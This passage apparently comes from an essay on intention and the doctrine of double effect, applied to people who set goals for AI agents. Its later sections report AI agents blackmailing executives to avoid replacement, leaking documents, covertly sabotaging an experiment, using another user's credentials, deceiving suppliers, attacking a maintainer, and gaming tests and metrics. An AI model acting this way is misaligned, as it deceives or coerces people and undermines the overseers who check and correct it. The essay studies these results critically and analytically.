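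Duff treats good side effects differently. A manufacturer who opens a factory in a poor town because labour is cheap knows that this will help the unemployed, but Duff denies that the manufacturer helps them intentionally. Joshua Knobe's experiments later found that ordinary people also tend to judge bad side effects intentional and good ones unintentional.

On this account, two people can agree on everything in a person's mind and still disagree about whether the person acted intentionally, a drawback that Duff accepts. He gives the example of an examiner who fails a bad thesis, knowing that this will end the student's career. A critic may say that the examiner ruined the career intentionally and must justify doing so. The examiner may answer that examiners should not consider a student's career at all. They disagree about an examiner's duties, so learning more about the examiner's thoughts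 would not settle the argument. Used this way, "intentionally" is a useful word for saying what someone must answer for, but a poor guide to what they had in mind.

### The doctrine of double effect

If intending a harm differs from foreseeing it, the difference may affect what people are allowed to do. The traditional statement of this idea is the doctrine of double effect, which historians usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. He argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence, because one act can have two effects and the person need only intend to save their own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a standard version by Joseph Mangan, from 1949, under which a person may do something with a foreseen good effect and a foreseen bad effect if it meets four conditions. Strategic Bomber is supposed to meet all of them:

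1. The action must be good in itself, or at least neutral. Attacking a munitions plant in a just war is supposed to qualify.
2. The person must intend the good effect and not the bad one. He intends to weaken the enemy, and only foresees the children's deaths.
3. The good effect must not come about by means of the bad one. The enemy is weaker because it has lost the plant, and would be just as weak if the children had been away that day. Terror Bomber fails this condition, since he weakens the enemy by killing children.
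4. There must be a sufficiently serious reason for allowing the bad effect. Destroying a plant that was about to close anyway would hardly justify the deaths of a school full of children.

Michael Walzer, who writes on the ethics of war, added that people must try to reduce the harm they foresee, even if this means taking more risk themselves. Discussions of the standard example, the permissible bombing, are weak on this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they never mention any duty to warn the civilians or move them away, although the rules of war include both.

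Catholic teaching absolutely forbids intending an innocent person's death. Secular versions of the doctrine of double effect often require only a stronger justification for causing a harm as a means than for causing it as a side effect. *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Moschella, 2023) is a recent defence of the doctrine.

The doctrine does not excuse every harm that a person did not intend. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) compares merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous with gravediggers who sold the same oil to create business. Only the gravediggers intended anyone to die. Both groups are murderers, and the doctrine does not excuse the merchants, because earning a living is not nearly a serious enough reason to cause those deaths. By contrast, *Plans and their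 Accomplishment* describes the maker of a rubella vaccine who knows that a few patients will die of side effects. If the benefit to public health is large enough, the maker is not to blame for those deaths, but may still be acting wrongly in another way, such as by exploiting staff.

The most familiar medical example rests on a mistake. People often use the doctrine to defend doctors who relieve a dying patient's pain with drugs that also shorten the patient's life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, specialists agree that opioids rarely shorten life when doctors use them properly. Doctors who believe otherwise may leave patients in unnecessary pain. The case still works as a thought experiment, but doctors should not base prescribing decisions on it.

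### The problem of closeness

The narrow view of intention and any moral rule that relies on it face a serious difficulty, because a person can describe their means so precisely that the description leaves out the harm.

Foot illustrates this with a party of cave explorers. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of the cave, trapping the others behind him as the water rises, and they have a stick of dynamite. Suppose they blow him up and then say that they did not intend to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Duff's test of failure seems to support them, because they needed him out of the way, and their plan would still have worked if he had somehow survived the explosion.

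Terror Bomber can try a similar argument. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that Terror Bomber doesn't strictly need the civilians to be dead. He only needs the enemy to think they are dead until the war is over, and he would lose nothing if they all came back to life afterwards. McMahan (1994) says in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that if we define intention this narrowly, the traditional doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive".

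There is a fairly good answer to Bennett. Terror Bomber wants people to believe that the civilians are dead, and his only way of achieving this is to kill them. Killing them is therefore a means to producing the belief, and he plans it, with all three of Bratman's marks. This answer doesn't work for the explorers' case, because the fat man's death is a result of blowing him to pieces, not a means to it.

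Foot responds that an event can be welcome under one description and unwelcome under another without becoming two events, only one of which a person aims at. Even if the explosion and the death are two events, she says, they are much too close together for the doctrine to separate them. She admits that the doctrine's defenders would have trouble saying how close is too close.

Duff proposes that if success logically requires an effect, a person who intends to succeed also intends the effect. Someone who means to conceal a corpse intends to prevent its burial, because a body that gets a funeral has not been concealed. Someone who drinks a bottle of whisky need not intend the hangover, because a person can finish the bottle and wake up feeling fine. Duff finds beheading harder to classify, because someone who beheads a person surely intends their death, yet it is not clear that the connection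 is a matter of logic. He is also inclined to say, though he is not certain, that a man who blows up an aircraft in flight for the insurance intends to kill those on board, because destroying the aircraft includes destroying whatever is in it. That would count against treating their deaths as a side effect.

Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, avoids having to decide whether the person intended the harm by asking instead whether they meant to affect the victim for a purpose. If they did, and the victim suffers harm as a result, he would make the choice harder to justify. The explorers plainly mean to do something to the fat man, and it kills him. Terror Bomber means to do something to the civilians. Strategic Bomber wants nothing from the children, and his plan would work just as well if they weren't there. Quinn thinks the explorers and Terror Bomber show a special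 kind of disrespect, because they presume that their victims are available for their purposes.

Quinn's proposal fits the examples better than any attempt to measure closeness, but it also applies to some people who seem to act well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a surgeon who tries a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his comrades. Both deliberately involve someone in a way that may kill him. Quinn can reply that he asks only for a stronger justification, and that neither the surgeon nor the soldier treats an unwilling person as available. His proposal does not show that the explorers intended the death. He accepts that some of the harms the doctrine seems to condemn may not be intentional, and gives a different reason for objecting to them.

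### Whether intention decides what is permissible

Other critics think the doctrine fails even where it is clear what a person intends. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot who has orders to bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital and asks whether he may. She says it would be absurd to answer that it depends on what he would be intending as he dropped the bombs. In her view, he needs to know about the war, the factory and the number of children. According to Cavanaugh's *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, Anscombe uses the distinction between intending and foreseeing to evaluate acts, while Thomson thinks it only helps us evaluate the people who do them.

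According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon similarly holds that a bad intention can show what was wrong with a person's reasoning but cannot make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

Sidgwick had discussed a similar case, which he took from Bentham. A man prosecutes someone out of malice, but believes the accused is guilty and has a duty to prosecute. Sidgwick thought it would be absurd to say that the man should let the accused go because he can't rid himself of his malice. But Sidgwick also noticed that malice tends to affect how a man prosecutes. He may be tempted to take unfair advantage of his enemy or to add gratuitous insults.

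Defenders of double effect can build on this. Foot compares the driver of a runaway tram, who steers away from five workmen towards one, with a judge who has an innocent man executed to stop a riot. The driver would not jump down and kill the one workman with a crowbar if he found a foothold in the side of the tunnel, but the judge would have to find another way to kill the innocent man if the hanging failed. So we can predict from a person's intention what they will do if things go differently. Scanlon can accept that but say that the wrong lies in the further things the person would do. Foot herself did not think the comparison rescued the doctrine. She came to believe that the judge acts wrongly because he injures one person to help others, and the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them.

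A better reply is that Thomson has misdescribed the pilot's question. The pilot is choosing between plans that each already have a purpose, so he doesn't have to examine his own mind. "May I kill these children to frighten their parents?" is a question about what to do. Rozeboom's account of deliberation supports this reply, since he holds that nobody can seriously consider an option without giving it some end. But the reply is less convincing when two plans would involve exactly the same movements and the same deaths, whatever happened. It is then hard to see what complaint the victims could have about one plan and not the other.

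*Intention, Character, and Double Effect* defends the doctrine by arguing that people who intend a death shape their own characters differently from people who knowingly cause one as a side effect. It gives the example of a parent who would forbid a child to make a sibling envious, whether for its own sake or to win a bet. This may be true, but Thomson could agree with nearly all of it, because it is about what sort of person someone becomes.

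Anscombe's strongest reason for distinguishing intended from foreseen effects was her belief that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. An absolute ban like this must be one people can always obey. Suppose a murderer threatens to kill two people unless you kill one. If the ban covered every death you foresaw and could have prevented, you would break it whatever you did. If it covers only the deaths you intend, you can obey it by refusing. The argument will not persuade anyone who rejects absolute bans, and some who accept them may prefer to rely on Foot's distinction between injuring and failing to help.

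Thomson and Scanlon can accept Bratman's account of how his two pilots differ, but they deny that the difference determines which pilot is permitted to drop the bombs.

### The rival shop again

The owner in the shop example expects a rival to lose sales. Suppose the rival finds new customers and loses no sales. The owner's profit still rises, so the plan has not failed. By Duff's test, then, the owner did not intend the loss.

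Bratman's marks of intention support the same conclusion, although they need to be applied with care when an AI agent does the planning. An owner who leaves the methods to the agent doesn't work out how to harm the rival or how to raise profit, so a more useful test is what the owner would do on hearing that profit was up and the rival was flourishing too. An owner who wasn't trying to harm the rival would be content. An owner who wanted to ruin the rival and then raise prices would tell the agent to try harder, and that owner does intend the rival's loss as a means to profit.

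The remaining difficulty is closeness, the suspicion that the shop's gain and the rival's loss are really one event. But the owner asked for more profit, which can rise without any customer changing shops, for instance if the agent finds a cheaper supplier. If the owner had told the agent to win over the rival's regular customers, success would logically require those customers to take at least some of their trade away from the rival, and the owner would intend that. Even then, the rival's total sales might not fall, or they might fall by more than the shop gains, if customers who used to spend £30 at the rival now spend £20 at the shop. Since the two totals can change separately, it seems best to treat the rival's overall loss as a side effect, even if the gain and loss of some individual sales are too close to separate.

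Whether the owner causes the loss intentionally is a separate question, which on Duff's account depends on whether the loss is a reason against the plan that the owner ought to consider. In ordinary competition it probably isn't, and the owner can answer much as the examiner did. It would be such a reason if the owner had promised the rival not to compete for the same customers.

The table assumes an honest owner who wants only more profit and is confident that the agent will deliver it.

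| View | Does the owner intend the rival's loss, foreseen as near-certain? | Does the owner intend the invented reviews, which the owner did not foresee? |
|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | Yes | No |
| Anscombe | No: the loss is neither the owner's end nor a means to it | No |
| Bratman | No: the owner would not plan for it, protect it or pursue it | No |
| Duff | No, though the owner may cause it intentionally if it was a reason against the plan | No |

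The doctrine of double effect adds little here, because it concerns harms that would be wrong to cause as a means, and a competitor's lost trade is not normally such a harm.

The owner intends the loss only under Sidgwick's definition, and only because the owner foresaw it. If the owner had thought the agent would probably fail, the owner would not have intended the loss even under that definition. Nor did the owner intend the invented reviews under it, because the owner did not foresee them, however foreseeable they were. An owner who never reads about how such agents behave will foresee less and so, by Sidgwick's definition, intend less. Anscombe thought his view made this kind of excuse too easy.

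## Means the agent chooses for itself

Sidgwick, Anscombe, Bratman and Duff would all agree that the shop owner did not intend the invented reviews, because the owner never foresaw them. A simple argument for the opposite conclusion is that the reviews, unlike the rival's lost sales, helped produce the profit the owner had asked for, by bringing in buyers.

1. Whoever intends an end intends the means to it.
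2. Inventing reviews was a means to the owner's end.
3. So the owner intended the agent to invent reviews.

If this argument worked, it would apply to every useful step any agent takes, so specifiers would intend many things they know nothing about.

### Some means or other

The premise about ends and means resembles a narrower principle in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant holds that whoever wills an end also wills the "indispensably necessary" means within their power, so far as reason governs their actions. In his example, someone who wants to bisect a line exactly, and knows that the only reliable method is to draw two intersecting arcs from its ends, also wills the drawing of the arcs.

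The reviews don't fit Kant's principle, because the owner didn't know about them and they weren't indispensable. The agent could have raised profit by finding a cheaper supplier. Kant's phrase about reason also makes the principle a standard that people can fail to meet. A man who intends to get fit and never exercises is irrational, but he doesn't necessarily intend to exercise.

What the owner does intend is that the agent should use some means or other. Write I(…) for "the owner intends that…", and m for a means. Then

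I(there is some m that the agent uses)

does not entail

there is some m such that I(the agent uses m).

The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out the same ambiguity in 1956 with the example of a man who wants a sloop. The man may have a particular sloop in mind, or he may only want relief from "slooplessness", with no particular sloop in mind. Similarly, an owner who just asks for more profit usually has no particular method in mind.

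Bratman observes in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that most plans are partial and that people fill them in as they go. Someone might decide in January to visit their sister at Easter and leave the travel for later. When they book a train, they form a new intention that was not part of the January plan. If an AI agent books the train instead, it fills a gap that the traveller would otherwise have filled by deciding. The traveller has no intention about that train until they hear of it.

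A defender of the argument might reply that the owner accepted the agent's choices in advance by handing over control. That may make the owner liable for those choices, but it doesn't show that the owner intended them. A person who signs a blank cheque may well have to honour whatever amount the holder writes in, even though they did not intend that amount. Similarly, an owner who has to compensate customers for the agent's lies need not have intended the lies.

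The premise that the reviews were a means to the owner's end is also weaker than it seems. The owner presumably wanted a profitable shop that customers could trust, and fake reviews endanger that, even though they were certainly a means to a higher profit figure.

The argument does work when only one kind of method is available and the specifier knows it. Suppose the owner tells the agent to get the rival's customer list, knowing the rival would never sell or share it. The agent can't succeed without stealing the list or tricking somebody. This owner intends some dishonest method, even though the prompt doesn't mention one.

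### Four grades of means

In other cases, the answer depends on what the specifier knew about the means when they started the agent.

- *Prescribed.* The owner tells the agent to write fake reviews. The owner intends them as a means, just as if they had written the reviews themselves.
- *Foreseen and accepted.* The agent did this last quarter, and the owner starts it again with the same prompt, sure that it will do the same. An owner who is counting on the reviews would look for a way round if the review site blocked them, which is one of Bratman's marks of an intended means. An owner who dislikes the reviews, but wants the rest of the agent's work, would be relieved. That owner intends them only obliquely.
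- *Within a foreseen class.* The owner is sure that the agent will deceive customers somehow, but doesn't know how. The owner intends deception, at least obliquely, without intending reviews in particular.
- *Outside any foreseen class.* The owner expects better prices and brighter adverts. The reviews are no part of what this owner intended, however useful or foreseeable they were.

| What the owner knew at the start | (b) Invented reviews | (d) New advertising accounts |
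|---|---|---|
| Ordered the step | Intended | Intended |
| Was sure the agent would take this step | Intended, directly or obliquely | Intended, directly or obliquely |
| Was sure of the class but not the step | Intends deception of some kind | Intends some way round the budget |
| Suspected something of the kind | Not intended in English law, but perhaps reckless | The same |
| Had no idea | Not intended, but perhaps negligent | Not intended, but perhaps negligent |

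An owner who foresaw the accounts may have thought that opening them was an ordinary part of running advertising. That owner intended the accounts but not a breach of the budget. It is much harder, however, to foresee invented reviews without seeing that they are dishonest.

### What the law says about human delegates

In *R v Smith* (1960), which is unrelated to *DPP v Smith*, a man offered a mayor a bribe and said he only wanted to expose the mayor as corrupt. Ashton recounts that the court found he still intended to corrupt a public official. His trap depended on the mayor accepting a corrupt bargain, so he intended the bargain, whatever he planned to do afterwards. The case shows that a respectable purpose does not stop a prescribed means from being intentional. It is less helpful for means that someone else chooses, because Smith chose the bribe himself.

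The doctrine of innocent agency covers people who commit a crime through someone who doesn't realise what they are doing. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a preparation of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although the poison had reached the baby by a route she had not planned.

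Innocent agency treats another person's act as the defendant's own, but it does not supply an intention that the defendant never had. An AI agent resembles an innocent agent in that it too can reach a result by an unplanned route. However, the mother intended the death and would have been surprised only by the route, whereas the shop owner intended a profit and would be surprised by the wrongdoing itself.

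Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, doubts that the doctrine fits AI, because it covers someone who uses an innocent person as if that person were an instrument, and an AI system actually is one. Coco would therefore say that the human commits the crime directly, but accepts that this makes little difference because the human counts as a perpetrator either way.

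*DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978) is a closer parallel for the foreseen class. Maxwell drove ahead of a car carrying members of a loyalist paramilitary group to guide them to a country pub. He knew they were planning an attack but not what form it would take. They threw a pipe bomb into the pub. The House of Lords held that a helper who leaves the choice of crime to others is guilty if the others choose from the range he had in mind. By analogy, an owner who expected either fake reviews or fake discounts, and didn't mind which, could not escape responsibility by saying the agent made the final choice.

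Unlike *Maxwell*, which mainly concerns what a helper must know, *Jogee* concerns what a helper must intend. Jogee was outside a house, shouting encouragement, when his friend stabbed a man to death inside. The trial judge had told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he realised that his friend might use a knife to cause serious harm. The Supreme Court set aside his murder conviction because such foresight is only evidence of intention. A jury at a retrial convicted him of manslaughter.

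The court also accepted that an intention can be conditional. Armed bank robbers usually hope that they won't have to shoot anyone, but they may still intend to shoot if they meet resistance. Similarly, some owners may hope that the agent will sell honestly but be content for it to lie if honest selling fails. This condition could realistically arise. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) found that many simulated businesses run by AI agents went bankrupt, and that agents under pressure to recover losses often chose harmful ways to do it. An owner who merely realises that the agent might lie, and would stop it if they could, does not have this conditional intention.

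An owner may avoid finding out what the agent is doing, but courts sometimes treat wilful blindness to a fact as knowledge of it. In *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a US patent case, a company copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a belief that the fact very probably exists and deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. An owner who notices a suspicious burst of five-star reviews and turns off the agent's activity reports could meet both requirements, while one who is too busy to read the reports probably meets neither. When the owner first writes the prompt, the reviews don't yet exist, so the owner can be blind only to how the agent tends to behave.

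The analogy with human delegates fails in some important ways. The owner could be an accessory to a manager's fraud, but not to an AI agent's, because an AI agent can't be guilty of fraud. Managers also have their own reasons to obey the law, including the fear of prison, so an owner who asks one for more profit can usually assume the manager will pursue it legally. With an AI agent, the owner has to rely on training they can't inspect. But an agent makes intention easier to prove in one way, because a specifier's instructions are often on record, while jurors usually have to infer what two accomplices intended from their behavior.

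### Why an expert may foresee the class and not the act

Researchers have long expected agents to look for extra resources and access. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that, unless its designers took care to prevent it, even a machine built only to play chess would resist being switched off and try to acquire more computing power, because both would help it win. Nick Bostrom argued more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that some means are useful for almost any goal. They include staying in operation, keeping the same goals, becoming more capable and gaining resources. He called this instrumental convergence.

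Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A fork in a road illustrates the reasoning. The left branch leads to a single outcome, and the right branch leads to a junction with n further outcomes to choose from. Suppose we know nothing about the traveller's goal, so that each of the n + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the one that serves it best. Then

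P(the best outcome lies to the right) = n / (n + 1)

This is 75% when there are three outcomes on the right and 99% when there are 99. Similarly, a larger advertising budget gives an agent more options, whatever it is selling.

The theorem concerns perfect planners in simplified environments, and a trained language model is not a perfect planner with a random goal. J. Dmitri Gallow found more limited support for Bostrom in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). In his analysis, agents with randomly selected desires lean towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave them more options later. He found no similar bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

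*Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports more direct evidence. Researchers asked that model to submit a code change to the hosting site GitHub without giving it the necessary credentials. Instead of asking for access, it found and used another user's access token. Chocron and colleagues mention a more serious case from 2026, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

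Someone who knows all this might well expect an advertising agent to try to get around its budget, but would struggle to predict that it would open accounts in the owner's name. Bostrom similarly warned that an agent may pursue a predictable kind of means in ways that would not occur to us. An expert can therefore foresee the kind of outcome that (d) belongs to, but usually can't predict the specific step the agent will take.

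### Anthropic's tests of 16 models

In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of whether models with harmless goals would choose harmful means. Sixteen models from several developers each played "Alex", an agent that could read all of a fictional company's email and send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was abandoning that goal, that an executive called Kyle was about to replace Alex with a system that had the opposite goal, and that Kyle was having an affair. The experimenters wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way to prevent the replacement. They ran each model 100 times.

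They also tried the threat of replacement without any conflict over goals. In a separate scenario, the goals conflicted but nobody threatened the agent, and it could leak confidential documents to a competitor that shared its goal. The results for half the models give an idea of the range:

| Model | Blackmail, with conflict and threat | Blackmail, with threat only | Leak, with conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
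| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

Without a conflict or a threat, no model blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked documents, once. Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals in the leaking scenario. The model leaked documents under every goal, at rates ranging from 2% when told to put ethical principles first to 84% when told to promote individual autonomy.

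These results support the idea that many goals favour similar means, but they give little support to the argument that the people who set the goals intend those means. In the main version, the blackmail served a gothat the company had given up. In the version where the agent was only threatened with replacement, its replacement had the same goals and worked better, so the blackmail did nothing for the company.

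Nor would a developer who had read the 96% figure necessarily foresee blackmail as virtually certain. That figure is the chance of blackmail once the agent is in this situation. Suppose that one email agent in 10,000 ever faces replacement while holding a secret about the person responsible. The chance that a given agent will get into that situation and blackmail someone is then

1/10,000 × 0.96 ≈ 0.01%.

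The tests were also artificial, as Anthropic acknowledged. They left the models few alternatives and put the incriminating details close together. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. In a longer account of the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain that such a score can mislead, because training on scenarios very like the test reduced misconduct in the test without improving behaviour in their broader checks. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked better.

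Researchers still find new problems when they test new scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of an AI experiment that the models had already objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of those it did so covertly, for example by replacing the experiment's data with zeros. One other model interfered covertly in a single run, and the remaining ten never did. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these numbers are little guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use. But someone who had read the results and gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a similar job would have reason to expect covert interference, without knowing what form it would take.

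### How the description changes the answer

When an agent can choose among many methods, it is hard to foresee that it will use any particular one. Suppose an owner knows that the agent is 99% likely to deceive customers in exactly one of twenty equally likely ways, one of which is writing fake reviews. The chance of fake reviews is then 0.99/20, or about 5%. The outcome is virtually certain if described as "deceiving customers" but unlikely if described as "writing fake reviews". If the law used the narrower description, owners could avoid a finding of oblique intention by choosing a more inventive agent.

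Criminal law often avoids this problem by specifying the result and leaving the method open. Someone who knows that a bomb will kill an aircraft's crew need not know whether the blast or the fall will kill them. But a description can also be too broad. An owner may be sure that the agent will "seek more budget" without foreseeing unauthorised accounts, since the agent could simply ask for more. Foreseeing a class of acts helps show what someone intended only if the description of that class includes what was wrong with the act.

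Negligence allows a broader description of the harm. The Law Commission offers two explanations for why its imaginary cleaning robot hurt an infant. The robot might have mistaken the child for rubbish, or it might have worked out that the home would stay cleaner if the child could not make a mess. The injury would be an accident on the first explanation and a chosen means on the second. This difference doesn't affect foreseeability in negligence, because injury to a child is a foreseeable kind of harm either way. Oblique intention would require the makers to have known that the robot was virtually certain to injure a child, but an enormous number of tests without an injury had given them every reason to believe it wouldn't.

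### "Whatever it takes" and "by lawful means only"

The instructions for the simulated vending business tell the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three models colluded with competitors, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to conceal duplicate shipments.

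An owner who writes "whatever it takes" may mean no more than "work hard", as people usually do when they say it to an employee. The phrase is evidence of intention only if it reflects what the owner had in mind. Someone who has read about the suppliers, and uses the phrase because dishonest agents earn more, has accepted a class of dishonest means. Someone who copied it from a template has not. (Experiments suggest that people do use vague instructions to get dishonest results without asking for them.)

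An instruction to act "by lawful means only" makes honesty part of the plan, so an agent that invents reviews has departed from it. But giving the instruction doesn't change what the owner knows about how the agent is likely to act. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% and its rate of leaking documents from 96% to 75%. A specifier who expected a 75% chance of a leak despite such a ban would probably be reckless, but the leak would not be virtually certain. The instruction matters even less if the specifier knows that no lawful method can succeed, as with the rival's customer list.

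### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In one incident from early 2026, the operator's instructions are public. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces an account by Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library. After Shambaugh rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun, the agent published a 1,100-word attack on him. Lynch and colleagues describe the attack as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision, which would make it a means of getting the code accepted.

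According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog often about its work. When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". A file describing the agent's personality contained instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down. Its bans on obnoxious behaviour and leaking private information were followed by the line "Everything else is fair game."

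The operator therefore prescribed blogging as a means, but not attacking a maintainer. They deny ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. A personal attack is hard to reconcile with the ban on obnoxious behaviour, although "Everything else is fair game" might suggest that the operator had accepted nearly any method in advance. If the operator is telling the truth, they probably did not foresee any class of means that included the attack.

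Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, the chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and the chance that a human was only pretending to be an agent at 5%. If the agent acted alone but the operator wrote the combative parts of its personality file, Shambaugh thinks the attack was a predictable result of negligence or apathy. But the file invited the agent to edit it, and the operator says they don't know when the line "Don't stand down" appeared.

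After publishing the attack, the agent reported that people were reacting badly. The operator told it to "act more professional" and kept it running for six days after the attack appeared. This does not show that the operator intended the attack, because it had already happened. But if they had read the post by then and chose to leave it online, they could foresee that it would keep damaging Shambaugh's reputation. If they suspected what it contained and avoided reading it for that reason, that begins to look like wilful blindness.

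## Results that satisfy the wording of a goal and miss its purpose

The invented reviews and the extra advertising accounts at least help the shop make money. The early bookings in outcome (c) only raise this quarter's profit figure, so they are a case of specification gaming.

### How a measure and its purpose come apart

People often can't measure what they want, so they pick something easier to measure that usually rises along with it. Suppose the shop's agent can choose one of three plans:

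| Plan | Rise in this quarter's profit figure | Real gain to the business |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cheaper supplier | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Improve the adverts | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| Book next quarter's orders early | £8,000 | £0 |

An agent that considered only suppliers and adverts could rank its plans by the quarterly figure and still choose the best one for the owner. The figure misleads only once the agent thinks of booking orders early. More generally, the measured gain from a plan *a* is

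M(a) = V(a) + E(a)

where V is the gain the specifier cares about and E is the error in the measure. An agent looking for the largest M will favour a plan with a large error just as much as one with a large real gain. The more plans it can search through, the more likely it is to find one where the error is enormous.

The classic example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that researchers training an agent on the game assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles knocking them over. Its boat repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet it scored on average 20% more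 than human players.

Rewards for partial progress can change which strategy is best, as DeepMind (2020) pointed out using the same game, unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means that the agent gains points for reaching a better position and loses the same number for leaving it. If Φ(s) is the value of position s, a move from s to s′ earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A boat that goes from A to B to C and back to A then earns

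[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

so there is no point in going round in circles. (The full version also allows for discounting later rewards.) In CoastRunners, the targets paid out again on every lap. But this remedy requires somebody to say how good each position is, and nobody has a formula like that for a shop.

### Coding agents and their tests

Programmers now get more code from agents than they can read, so they often rely on automated tests to judge it. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests that checked features one at a time. They withheld other tests that used the same features in combination, as a real user would. They measured gaming by the gap between the pass rates on the visible and withheld tests.

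One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up the answers in that table, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

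Such blatant tricks were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. That looks more like poor work than cheating, but we can't tell which it is from the size of the gap between the two scores.

The CoastRunners agent had no concept of a race, but there is sometimes better evidence that an agent can recognize when its plan departs from the user's intention. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model's code found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed. It also interfered with the timing so that it seemed to run almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention,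 and it answered "no" every time.

This difference matters for how we describe the agent, but not much for what the human intended. If o3 could tell that the user wanted something else, that is evidence that the user had made their intention fairly clear.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings. In one, models recorded sales on the last day of a quarter and could meet a quota only by logging an invalid sale, such as a colleague's or one with too large a discount. Another tested whether models acting as customer-service agents would withhold a rating link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones. Every model tested gamed its instructions in most of the settings.

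### Why the early bookings are not a side effect of success

Under the Law Commission's 1993 wording, the owner intends the rival's lost sales because they come with success. That reasoning doesn't work for the early bookings. Suppose the shop was going to make £20,000 in each of two quarters. The agent moves £8,000 from the second quarter to the first, so the owner sees £28,000 and then £12,000. The total is still £40,000, so the owner doesn't have the higher-earning business they wanted, and the early bookings can't be a side effect of success.

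Even if the owner's purpose was just the higher quarterly figure they asked for, so that they got what they wanted, the figure could have risen without early bookings. A cheaper supplier would have raised it too. For that purpose to make the early bookings intended as well, the owner would have to know that the agent had no other way to raise the figure.

The *Woollin* test doesn't depend on success, so it could cover an owner who was virtually certain that the agent would game the figure. But an owner who wanted a better business would seem to have little reason to start an agent they were sure would only rearrange the accounts.

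### What the owner asked for and what the owner meant

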